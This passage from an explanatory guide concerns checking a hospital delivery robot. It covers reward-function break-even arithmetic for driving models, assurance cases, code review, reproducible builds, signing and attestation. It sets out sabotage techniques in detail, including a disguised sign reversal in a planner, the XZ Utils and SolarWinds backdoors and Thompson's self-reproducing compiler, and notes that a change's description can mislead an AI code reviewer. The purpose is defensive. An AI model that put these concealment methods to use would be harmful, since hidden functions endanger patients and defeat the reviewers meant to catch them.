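None of the ISO scope statements mentions a maker who intends to deceive. Under them, the manufacturer does the work, so it draws up the list of threats itself. Regulation 155 comes closer to covering deliberate harm from inside the company. Its Annex 5 lists 69 attack vectors or risks, and one example, according to the vehicle-security company VicOne, is abuse of privilege by staff. A car maker therefore has to consider sabotage by its own employees, and an outside authority reviews the result. According to The Art of Service's *UNECE WP.29 R155*, a commercial summary, the maker may retain part of the documentation but must open it for inspection and keep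 it available for at least ten years after production ends.

That access would help an inspector who knew what to ask for. It would help much less against a company that had left a function out of its documents, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, which also had official approval. The hospital would do better to write its own threat analysis or commission one from somebody the maker doesn't pay.

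### How many deliveries one accident is worth

The claim about the objective is the easiest to start checking, because part of it needs only arithmetic. Many driving models learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that sets the rewards.

Suppose the designer gives a car +1 for each kilometre and −100 for each crash. If the car crashes once every 100 km, it collects 100 − 100 = 0, which is what it would get for staying parked. If it crashes once every 110 km, it collects +10. By this objective, driving that badly is better than not driving at all. The rule is

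break-even distance = penalty for one crash ÷ reward for one kilometre

The hospital robot might score +1 for each delivery and −100 for each collision with a person. At 50 deliveries a day, a robot that hits someone every two days scores zero, the same as one that stays on its charger. If the hospital would accept at most one collision with a person in ten years, the penalty has to be at least 50 × 365 × 10 = 182,500 points.

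The inspector also has to know what the robot scores for standing still. If the designer subtracts 1 for every delivery it fails to make, a day in the charger scores −50. A day with 50 deliveries and one collision also scores −50, so the break-even rate doubles to one collision a day. Other terms raise the score for standing still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes bonuses for each time step without a collision, which a parked car would also collect.

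The same reasoning applies to a planner that doesn't learn. In the hospital robot's formula J = L + w × C, the weight w sets how much extra distance the robot will travel to avoid being close to people. With w = 3, it will go up to three metres out of its way to avoid one unit of closeness. An inspector can ask people on the ward whether three metres is enough.

#### What happened when researchers checked

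Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied checks of this kind to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They gathered 19 papers and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. For nine of the ten, they could compare the scores of a car that stays parked and one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

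They then worked out how much risk each function would tolerate. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

p × (score for success) + (1 − p) × (score for a crash) = score for staying parked

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with +10 for success, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked score equally when the probability of success, p, is 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, so it ranks above a parked one. To convert the break-even rate into a distance, Knox and his co-authors add half a trip for the drive that ended in the crash. With trips of 10 km, that makes one crash per 55 km.

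Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. This shows that competent people can publish an objective without doing a calculation that takes a few minutes. It doesn't show how companies program the cars they sell, because the functions came from research projects several years ago, one of them for a racing game.

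A small crash penalty can make sense early in training. Untrained software crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn that the safest policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. An inspector should therefore ask which value applied at the end of training.

Some of their other checks need no arithmetic. In 13 of the 19 papers, the designers rewarded a way of driving as well as its results. One design penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A delivery robot rewarded for keeping to the middle of a corridor might be slow to make way for a hospital bed. A robot also ignores anything its objective leaves out, so one whose formula contains only route length and closeness to people has no reason to avoid blocking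 a fire door.

All eight teams that described their design process said they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove well. This fits the reward values to the places where the team tested, and nobody can then explain why the penalty for a collision is 50 rather than 5,000.

#### Later objectives

Some recent papers still use low collision penalties. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated driver gets +1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for each collision, and may continue after a collision. A driver that hits another car once and still arrives scores +0.25, more than it would get for staying put. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives +100 for arrival and −50 for a collision. On those two numbers alone, one arrival offsets two collisions, although the full formula has other terms that would change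 the total.

A careless driver can be useful in a simulation. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, wanted a varied population of drivers, so they drew the collision coefficient at random between 0 and 1. The penalty for a collision is that coefficient times (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second. Each waypoint reached earns 0.25 points. At 10 m/s, a driver with a coefficient of 1 loses 2 points in a collision, the reward for eight waypoints, while a driver with a coefficient of 0.05 loses 0.1 points, less than half the reward for one.

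The model receives the coefficient as an input. If a maker put a model like this into a real car, a single stored number could determine how strongly the car avoided collisions. An inspector would have to check that number as carefully as the model's weights.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) has a stricter design. If the car collides during a 3.2-second stretch, −5 replaces its whole reward for that stretch, so going fast just before the collision can't offset the penalty. The inspector would still need to know the reward for a collision-free stretch to work out the break-even rate.

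A better objective doesn't guarantee good driving, either. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), one version of a reward that took account of risk cut the collision rate from 42.5% to 35.5% at one simulated traffic density, which still meant a crash on more than a third of drives. The complete version had the highest success rate. Reviewing the objective shows only what the designers asked for, so builders have to test the model to find out what it learned.

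#### Asking people to rank the results

The break-even check catches objectives that are badly wrong about accidents. It says little about whether people would like the rest of the robot's behaviour, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) noted the absence of any framework for validating a reward function. One partial answer is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced. People look at pairs of runs and say which of the two is better, and a program checks whether the reward function ranks them the same way. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

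(agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of pairs

so it goes from −1 to 1. If ward staff compared 20 pairs of recorded deliveries and the robot's objective agreed with them on 18, it would score (18 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.8.

Even with a good coefficient, one of the two disagreements might be a pair in which the objective ranks the run where the robot hit a visitor above the other run. The coefficient gives this the same weight as a disagreement about which lift to take, so somebody has to look at the disagreements themselves.

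Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the measure in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* with 11 practitioners who were tuning the reward for a simple moon-landing game. Six of them could see the coefficient, and software trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and results varied widely within them. Tuning was slow even with the coefficient, as those who could see it still changed their weights 44 times on average.

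### The assurance case

By this stage the builder has a list of hazards, a list of threats, some arithmetic and six claims. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim about a machine to the evidence for it. To support the limit on harm, for example, the builder might claim that the robot can't exceed 1.5 m/s even if its planner orders it to. Under that would come the reason, a separate speed limiter, and under the reason would come the test record. The builder also has to argue that 45 joules is low enough for a ward with frail patients, because a correct measurement of an unsafe speed proves nothing useful. (Limits on stopping distance need an argument of their own.)

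UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is built around such a case. It doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles. The maker has to argue that the product is acceptably safe where it is meant to operate, and the standard supplies long lists of matters that the argument should address. For the delivery robot, a one-page summary might look like this:

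| Claim | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is acceptable | Break-even rates, and staff rankings of recorded runs | The hospital's safety committee, with a patient on it |
| The code does nothing extra | A review record for every change | Programmers who didn't write it |
| The robot runs that code | A match between the installed files and an independent build | An outside laboratory |
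| The models hold no concealed response | Training records and screening results | Specialists with access to the weights |
| Only declared channels exist | A search for ports and radios, and a log of network traffic | The hospital's IT department |
| Harm stays bounded | Speed and force measured while the main software demands full power | A test laboratory |

The last column matters because a maker can write a thorough case for a robot with a hidden function by leaving that function out, and an assessor who reads only the maker's documents may find no flaw in the argument. Someone other than the maker therefore has to collect at least some of the evidence from the machine itself.

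Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised assurance cases even where everyone is honest. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop when they have enough. She would rather have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe. Critics usually cite the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long.

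Defenders of assurance cases reply that an independent assessor should test the argument, and UL 4600 calls for one. This is reasonable, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that firm too. Formal independence is not enough if the assessor sees only what the maker hands over, or expects that objecting will lose them the next contract.

Recording the counter-evidence seems the better safeguard because it depends less on one person's courage. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed that engineers write down every reason to doubt a claim, which they call a defeater, and try to eliminate each one. Under the claim "only declared channels exist", an entry might record that the robot contacts an unlisted address at 3:10 every morning. The entry stays open until somebody explains the connection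 and an assessor confirms the explanation on the robot. Before it sees the list, the hospital should decide which open entries would stop it from buying.

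## Reviewing the source code and every change to it

To support the claim that a robot's code does nothing beyond its specification, a builder needs a record that someone other than the author examined every line. For a finished robot, reviewers have to read all of the code once. After that, they can concentrate on changes, provided that nobody can change the code without their knowledge.

### Who may change the code, and who approves it

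The builder starts by listing every account that can alter the robot's source code, settings, tests, downloaded packages or the scripts that assemble them. Each account should belong to one named person, since a shared login hides who made a change. A version control system records each change with its author and date, and the builder locks the main copy so that nobody can edit it directly.

A programmer who wants to change the code submits a proposal, which many teams call a pull request. A second person reads it, and the system adds it to the main copy only after that person approves. Some common settings let the author edit the proposal after approval, so unreviewed code can reach the main copy. Any edit should therefore cancel the approval. Administrators can often skip the review, and the builder should at least log every time they do. Tests and build scripts need the same approval as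 the program, because an attacker can hide code there too, as the attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor did.

When an AI tool writes the code, the person who asked for it should count as the author. Otherwise that person could approve the change without anyone else having seen it.

Under this rule, Davis Lu, who planted the kill switch in his employer's servers, would have had to persuade a colleague to accept a function named "IsDLEnabledinAD". The rule offers less protection against two programmers who work together, and none against a maker whose managers want the function. A hospital that worries about the maker needs its own reviewer with access to the code.

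### Code that traces to nothing

Reviewers also need requirements to compare the code with. In requirement tracing, the builder links every requirement to the code that fulfils it and to at least one test. Makers of aircraft software already do this under DO-178C, the usual standard for onboard software. For the hospital robot, one requirement might be that the medicine drawer opens only for an authorised badge. The builder would link it to the function that opens the drawer and to two tests, one with an authorised badge and one without.

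Reviewers can follow the links from requirements to code to find what the programmers forgot, but following them from code back to requirements matters more here because it shows what the programmers added. If the drawer also opens for a fixed keypad code, no requirement will mention it, and the reviewer can ask what it is for.

A tool that records which lines of the program execute can help find such additions. The builder runs all the tests with the tool on, then asks for an explanation of every line that didn't run. A line that weakens the brakes after 5,000 operating hours won't run in a test that simulates ten minutes. A programmer could evade this check by putting the condition and both brake settings on one line, which would run in every test. The tool should therefore also record whether each condition has come out both true and false.

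Most of the leftover code will be innocent, such as code for a broken sensor or another model of robot. The builder should still delete whatever the robot doesn't need, because a reviewer can question 40 leftover lines but will probably skim 4,000.

A programmer who hides a function could also write a requirement for it, so somebody outside the programming team should approve the requirements. Even then, tracing reveals only functions that no requirement covers. Tesla's "rolling stop" had seven defined conditions, so it would probably have passed.

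### Following outside data to a motor

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it. Simple tools search for suspicious patterns, such as a comparison with a fixed password. More advanced tools use data-flow analysis, which can determine whether somebody outside the robot can influence what its motors do.

Suppose the hospital's server sends the robot a speed. A data-flow tool would follow it like this:

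1. The program stores the number in a variable called `requested`. The tool marks that variable "from the network".
2. The program multiplies `requested` by a factor for the load and stores the result in `speed`. The tool marks `speed` as well, because marked data went into it.
3. The program passes `speed` to a function called `drive`, and the tool carries the mark into that function.
4. `drive` sends the number to the motor controller. The tool reports the whole path with its line numbers.

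Programmers call the starting point a source, the sensitive command a sink and the mark a taint. If the program rejects speeds above 1.5 m/s somewhere along the path, the tool can remove the taint, but an engineer first has to list the functions that count as checks. The tool wouldn't detect that a check allowed 15 m/s instead of 1.5.

*Detecting Insecure Code Patterns in Industrial Robot Programs* (Pogliani, Maggi and colleagues, 2020) presents such a tool for factory robot arms. The tool works out the order in which instructions can run within each function, then links the functions and follows the data through them. In one program for KUKA arms, it traced a number read from the network on line 180 to a movement command on line 73. It can process thousands of lines in a few seconds.

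### The Rogue Automation study

The tool is part of a larger study by the security company Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano, a university. Trend Micro (2020) announced the results on 4 August 2020. The study covers robot arms that repeat programmed movements. These are less autonomous than a delivery robot, but the study provides unusually direct evidence about code that moves machinery.

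*Rogue Automation*, by Maggi and Pogliani, examines the programming languages of eight robot makers: ABB, Comau, Denso, Fanuc, Kawasaki, KUKA, Mitsubishi and Universal Robots. All eight let a program exchange data with other machines. The languages of ABB, Comau, Denso and Fanuc also let a program load more code while it runs. An attacker who altered such a program could add a short routine that fetches the harmful part later, so a reviewer would never see that part. A builder should forbid loading code at run time, or restrict it to files that have passed review.

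The languages had no permission system. A phone app needs permission before it can use the microphone, but a robot program that was allowed to run could use the network, files and motors without restriction.

The researchers then scanned the public programs they could find. The sample was 100 files from 21 projects by Maggi and Pogliani's count and 91 files in 22 programs in the academic paper, though people often describe it as 100 programs. Both counts include 16 with an unchecked path from the network to something sensitive. In 13 of them, outside data could steer the robot's movements, in two it could determine which function ran, and in one it could determine which files the program opened. Pogliani and colleagues found no program in the sample that checked such input properly.

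A web server for ABB robots exposed files. A few hundred users had downloaded it from ABB's app store before the company removed it. A comment in the code showed that its developer relied on the user's browser to check each request. An attacker doesn't have to use a browser, so a careful reader could have found the flaw from the comment alone.

In the laboratory, the researchers sent false coordinates to a robot arm whose safety system they had deliberately misconfigured. The arm hit an object and lost its gripper. With the safety system set up correctly, the arm stopped every time.

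#### What the tool got wrong

According to the paper, the tool reported 256 paths. Nine were false alarms, all in one program, because the tool failed to distinguish between different calls to the same function. It also missed three paths in a program where one task received coordinates and passed them through shared memory to another task running at the same time. Missing paths like these could be serious in mobile robots, because packages such as Nav2 consist of several programs that exchange messages. An analyst would have to tell the tool how data passes between them.

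A clean result can also mean that outside control bypasses the program. Among 41 KUKA programs with no network input the tool could recognise, 15 switched on one built-in remote-control interface and 13 switched on another. The controller then received movement data and acted on it directly.

The tool can also look for malicious patterns. One is a path from a stored file to the network, which may indicate data theft. Another is a path from the network into a code file and then to a command that executes the file. The tool detected malware that the researchers had written themselves, but they had already specified the patterns it should look for. They knew of no public malware in these languages to test it on, so its detection rate for malware written by other people is unknown.

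#### What has changed since 2020

The first responses concerned networks. ROS-Industrial, an open-source project whose connecting programs contained some of the flaws, advised users to isolate the link between the robot and the computer that commands it. *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave the same advice and warned that the problem affected many makers' products, both open-source and closed-source. Isolation keeps strangers off the link, but it doesn't help if someone takes over the commanding computer.

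Makers have since strengthened their controllers. FANUC America (2024) described its R-50iA as the first robot controller with third-party certification to IEC 62443-4-1 and 4-2, two parts of a security standard for industrial control systems. KUKA (2026) announced in July that its iiQKA.OS2 operating system had reached Security Level 2 under IEC 62443-4-2, which it called a first in robotics. DirectIndustry (2026) reported that from September 2026 KUKA's catalogue would contain only products that comply with new European rules. The testing company SGS confirmed in February that Dobot's CR 30H arms met the cybersecurity requirements in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026).

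These are improvements, but they may not fix the fault the researchers considered fundamental. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* asks makers for a permission system that limits what each program can do. KUKA's announcement mentions controlled access and secure communication, but no such permissions. A certificate for the controller is also little evidence that a program a contractor later writes for it is safe. Factories will keep many of the older controllers for years.

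### Settings deserve the same review

Maggi and Pogliani recommend keeping settings apart from code, as KUKA's language does by storing them in separate files. This makes a changed number easier to find but also easier to overlook, because a team may review its code files and let technicians edit the settings without review.

Every stored value that can affect movement should have a unit, an allowed range, a reason and a person responsible for it. For the clearance around people, an entry might read "1.0 m, never below 0.8 m, set after trials on Ward 6". A reviewer who sees the value changed to 0.1 m then knows something is wrong without understanding the planner. The program should also not start when a value is out of range, since somebody may change it after the review.

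### Reviewing a reversed sign

The hospital robot's planner shows how these checks work together. It scores each route with the formula J = L + w × C, where L is the route's length, C measures its closeness to people, and w is the weight given to that closeness. With w stored as 3, the 40 m route through the waiting room scores 70, so the planner chooses the route around the back, which has a lower score of 60.

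A programmer who wanted the robot to crowd people could replace the plus with a minus, which would lower the waiting-room score to 10. He could get the same result by leaving the code alone and changing the stored weight to −3.

A more careful saboteur would disguise the change as tidying. He proposes to replace "closeness", which rises as the robot gets nearer to people, with "clearance", which rises as it moves away. A minus sign would then be correct, because more clearance should lower a route's penalty. He renames the variable in six files and changes the sign, but the function that calculates the value still returns closeness. He also updates the test so that it passes only if the robot prefers a route with a "clearance" of 10 to one with 0.

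| Check | Plus becomes minus | Minus sign hidden in the renaming | Stored weight becomes −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader | Likely to notice | Likely to miss it without opening the function that calculates the number | Notices only if settings go through review |
| The unit test for the formula | Fails, as it should | Passes, because the author changed the expected answer | Passes if the test supplies its own weight of 3 |
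| Traceability check | Finds every link in place | Finds every link in place | Finds nothing unless a requirement limits the weight |
| Data-flow tool | Reports nothing new | Reports nothing new | May report an unchecked setting, but would have done so before the change |

The data-flow tool misses the first two changes because Pogliani and colleagues' version records only which values influence which others, so it can't distinguish a plus from a minus. Traceability misses them too, because the planner still has its requirement and its test. Traceability would have helped if the programmer had set the sign to change on a certain date, since no requirement would explain the date.

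A better test would run the whole planner with the settings the robot will use. The tester places simulated people in the waiting room and checks that the route's score doesn't fall. The score should rise from 40 to 70, but after any of the three changes it falls to 10 and the test fails. The programmer might try to alter this test too, so someone outside his team should have to approve changes to it.

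Thomas and Francillon would call the renamed version a deniable backdoor, because if somebody found it later, the programmer could say he had forgotten to update one function.

### How well people find disguised flaws

Scott Craver of Binghamton University started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005, and it ran at intervals until the 2015 edition. Entrants wrote short, readable C programs that concealed some misbehaviour, and judges preferred flaws that would pass for honest mistakes. The 2008 task was to write a program that blacked out part of a picture but still leaked what was underneath. John Meacham's winning program worked on an image format that stores brightness as written numbers, and it replaced every digit with a zero. A bright 255 became 000 and a dark 7 became 0, so the number of zeros still showed which parts of the blacked-out area had been light or dark.

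The contest shows that a short program can fool a reader, but not how often this happens, because the judges knew that every entry contained something hidden. David Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses studied underhanded code in 2020 and concluded that a few simple countermeasures could reduce the risk significantly. These include taking compiler warnings seriously and reformatting code automatically before anyone reads it.

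Controlled studies of code review have mostly used ordinary flaws rather than deliberately planted ones. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

In a more encouraging experiment, published in 2022, Larissa Braz and colleagues gave 150 participants a change to review and asked only some of them to pay attention to security. That request made participants eight times as likely to find the vulnerability, and adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further. So a builder can improve reviews considerably just by telling reviewers what to look for. On a robot, reviewers could ask which outsiders can influence a movement and what would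 happen if a number were negative. Neither experiment involved an opponent who had tailored the flaw to the reviewer, so detection rates for sabotage are probably lower.

AI reviewers also raise many false alarms. In 2025 the security company Semgrep ran two AI coding tools on 11 large open-source web applications. Claude Code, using the model Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, but only 14% of its reports were correct. OpenAI's Codex, using o4-mini, found 21, and 18% of its reports were correct. Newer models are much more capable, so these rates are probably out of date. Again, nobody had disguised the flaws on purpose. An AI reviewer also reads the comments and the description of a change, which a saboteur can write to mislead it.

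### When AI writes most of the code

AI tools can also produce code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of the changes carried the company's label for AI-written code.

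The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The company made up much of the difference with automation:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

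Because the total number of changes also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. About half of all changes still got a human approval without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, but the median reviewer approved twice as many changes without comment as before, and no more with comments. A written rule requiring a second person's approval can remain in place under these conditions but lose much of its value.

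The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring about obvious bugs but much less so about concealed functions, because developers reverse only the changes they know to be bad. The company studied makes customer-support software and had unlimited AI budgets, so a robot maker's figures may be quite different.

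He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A robot maker could let an AI reviewer approve a new colour for the tablet's buttons, but a person with enough time to read the changes should still review any that affect the objective, motor commands, movement settings or the tests that protect them. If reviewers can't keep up, the maker should make changes more slowly, because otherwise its assurance case will rely on reviews that were barely carried out.

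### Is open source safer?

Publishing the code lets a hospital hire its own reviewer instead of relying on the maker's. It also lets strangers look for flaws. Companies keep their production programs secret, so Rogue Automation scanned public code instead, and nobody knows whether the production programs are any better.

But the same study also shows that publishing code achieves little if nobody reviews it. The 16 flawed programs were open to everyone, and some belonged to a project that leading robot makers supported. OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, contained the serious Heartbleed flaw for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Developers also copy public code, which spreads its mistakes. After ABB withdrew the web server, people continued to share it on a forum. Publication also helps attackers find flaws, although they can study closed software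 too.

Open code is still the better choice for a buyer who will pay for a review, since the maker of a closed product may not allow one. A buyer who won't pay for a review gets much less from open code than they might expect from the label. When a supplier says that its robot is open source, the hospital should ask who has reviewed the current version, which parts they read and what they found. It should also ask whether the settings and trained weights are public, because a maker can publish the planner's formula and keep w secret.

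## Making sure the machine runs the code that was reviewed

Reviewers read a robot's source code, but the robot runs a file built from that code. A compiler translates the source into machine code, other tools package it with the settings and trained weights, and somebody installs the resulting file on the robot. Anyone who can interfere with one of these steps can change what the robot does without editing the reviewed source.

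Most of the checks along this path compare fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. If one digit in the file changes, about half of the fingerprint's bits change, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A hospital and a distant laboratory can therefore check whether their files are identical by reading 64 characters over the telephone.

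### Components and the build

The builder first lists every component of the robot's software, with its name, version, origin and fingerprint. The list should include the motor controllers' firmware, the settings and the trained weights, although a fingerprint identifies the weights without showing how they were trained. If a package turns out to have a flaw, the builder can search the list and find out the same day which robots contain it.

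The build should run on a server that starts empty every time, fetches only the listed components and rejects any with the wrong fingerprint. Nobody should be able to log in to the server during the build. In 2020, SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, learned that intruders had inserted malicious code into its product during the build. The source code its programmers worked on was clean. SolarWinds had signed and released the altered update, and up to 18,000 customers had installed it.

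The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 entered earlier, between the repository and the release. The project kept its source in a public repository but distributed each version as an archive. Such archives normally contain some generated files that aren't in the repository. A contributor using the name Jia Tan put an altered build script in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The script extracted code hidden in test files that looked damaged and added it to the finished library. The test files were also in the repository, but they did nothing without the altered script, which was only in the archives.

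On some Linux systems, the remote-login program loads that library, so the holder of a secret key could have run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions.

Someone who read all the readable code in the repository would have missed the script. A builder can avoid this particular trick by building from the exact repository version the reviewers approved and regenerating any other files. Where that isn't possible, somebody has to explain every difference between the archive and the repository.

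### Two builders, one fingerprint

A build is reproducible if it yields the same file, bit for bit, whenever somebody compiles the same source. This lets an outsider check the maker's work:

1. The maker gives an independent laboratory the approved source, the component list and the build instructions.
2. The maker and the laboratory each build the software on their own machines and record the fingerprint.
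3. A technician copies the installed software directly from the robot's storage chip and calculates its fingerprint. (Asking the robot for the number isn't enough, because altered software could give the expected answer.)
4. The hospital compares the three.

The fingerprints below are invented, and the table shows only their first four characters.

| Maker | Laboratory | Robot | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
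| 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e | The robot has the file that this source produces |
| 7c1e | 7c1e | b920 | Somebody installed another version or altered the file |
| 7c1e | 40fa | 7c1e | The build isn't reproducible, or something is wrong with one builder's source, tools or computer |

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. Many build tools write the current date or the name of the working folder into the finished file, or pack files in whatever order the disk returns them. The builder has to keep these details the same in every build before a comparison is useful. Serial numbers and calibration values differ from robot to robot, so the technician should compare them separately with their approved values.

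A match doesn't prove the source is harmless. Two builders who started from the altered XZ archive could have produced identical files with the same backdoor. Builders who use the same altered compiler could also get identical bad files.

### A compiler that adds what no source shows

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such a compiler in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He starts with a harmless example. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers need an existing compiler to compile each new version. Suppose they want it to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The resulting compiler accepts the symbol, so they can replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself. The number no longer appears in the source, but each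 compiler still builds it into the next one.

Thompson used the same effect to hide a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the program would also accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that reinserted both whenever the compiler compiled itself. After compiling the altered compiler once, he could delete both changes from its source, and the login program would stay compromised with "no trace in source anywhere".

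A compiler like this could reverse the sign in the hospital robot's planner, and every reviewer would still see the correct formula. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves.

He also tried the attack on another group at his employer, Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected it. However, the programmer thaliaarchi writes in online notes titled *Trusting Trust* that a Bell Labs colleague noticed the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. If the notes are right, comparing fingerprints would have exposed that version immediately.

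Wheeler's answer is to bring in a second compiler from another source. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and the other compiler T. The check goes as follows:

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the build has some variation that the inspector must explain first. A well-made Thompson compiler would pass this step.
2. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler, B. Its bytes will normally differ from A's because T translates the source in its own way. But B should behave as A is supposed to, since both come from the same source.
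3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If C and A are identical, the source accurately represents A. T doesn't contain Thompson's alterations, so B and C don't either, and any extra code in A would make A differ from C. To defeat the check, an attacker would also have to alter T to insert the same hidden code. Wheeler points out that T can be very slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as this doesn't affect the result.

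The method works only if compiler T can handle the source and compilation gives the same output on every run. An attacker could also alter other tools, such as the program that links the pieces together, so a careful inspector would run T on a different system. Someone still has to read s, because the method wouldn't detect a backdoor written openly in the compiler's source. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), demonstrates the method on GCC, a large and widely used compiler.

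A robot maker doesn't have to repeat all this for every release. A specialist can check one version of a compiler and publish its fingerprint, and makers can compare their own copies with it. In 2015, developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, and those copies added unwanted code to popular phone apps. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the altered copies did not reproduce themselves, and a fingerprint check on the download would have caught them. For most robot makers, the XZ backdoor is probably the more urgent lesson.

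### What a signature proves

Once the builders agree on a file, the maker signs it. A signing program combines the file's fingerprint with a private key that only the maker should hold, and the robot checks the result with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key released exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the file is harmless, or even that anyone reviewed it. Jia Tan's signature on the XZ archives and SolarWinds' signature on its altered update were both valid.

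Encrypting update files does not replace signing them. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists a weakness in Unitree's robots as CVE-2026-1442. Unitree encrypts its update files, but outsiders can obtain the key material and alter an update that a robot will then accept as genuine. As of 26 February 2026, the weakness appeared to affect all of the company's current models, but nobody had publicly documented a way to get such a file onto a robot without its owner's knowledge.

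If the same key encrypts and decrypts a file, anyone who extracts that key from a robot can also forge files. Signatures avoid this because the robot needs only the public key, which can't be used for forgery.

The private key should stay in a device that signs files without revealing it, and the maker can require two people to approve each signature. This makes sabotage harder for a lone insider, but it doesn't stop a company that wants to release a hostile update. It could even send the hostile version to one hospital and a clean one to everyone else. To make such targeting riskier, the maker can publish a list of every release's fingerprint, and the robot can refuse any file whose fingerprint isn't on it. Hospitals could then compare the files they received.

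A robot also needs protection against old versions of its own software. Suppose version 12 has a flaw that lets strangers control the robot, and version 13 corrects it. An attacker can bring the flaw back by installing version 12, which still has a valid signature. The robot can prevent this with a hardware counter that only goes up. Once the counter reaches 13, the robot rejects anything older. The maker should raise the counter only after the new version has worked properly, since the robot may need to return to the old version if the update fails.

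### Secure start-up and attestation

A signature is useful only if the robot checks it, and if the robot checks only at installation, someone could alter the file afterwards. Secure start-up repeats the check every time the robot switches on. A small program in memory that nobody can rewrite checks the next program's signature before starting it. That program then checks the one after it, and so on up to the planner, and the robot doesn't drive if any check fails.

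Attestation is a way for the robot to report a fingerprint of what it runs. During start-up, each program calculates the fingerprint of the next and passes it to a security chip. The chip updates a running total by the rule

new total = H(old total, new fingerprint)

where H is the fingerprint calculation. If three programs with fingerprints f₁, f₂ and f₃ start in that order, the total is H(H(H(0, f₁), f₂), f₃). Changing any program, or the order in which they start, gives a different total, and software can't simply set the total to a value of its choice.

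The hospital's server then sends the robot a random number. The chip signs the number and the total together, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares the total with one calculated from the laboratory's files. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an earlier valid answer.

The total covers only what the start-up programs measure. If they leave out the settings file, someone can reduce the distance the robot is set to keep from people without changing the total. A motor controller with its own firmware may also go unmeasured. The total reflects what the robot loaded at start-up, so it won't change if an intruder later alters code in working memory. A robot running genuine but flawed software also passes the check.

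### Remote access is part of the program

A robot that passes all of these checks can still take orders from a stranger later through remote access. An inspector should treat that access as part of the program and list every server, account and key that someone could use to send the robot commands or files. For each one, the hospital needs to know who controls it, what it permits and whether staff can turn it off.

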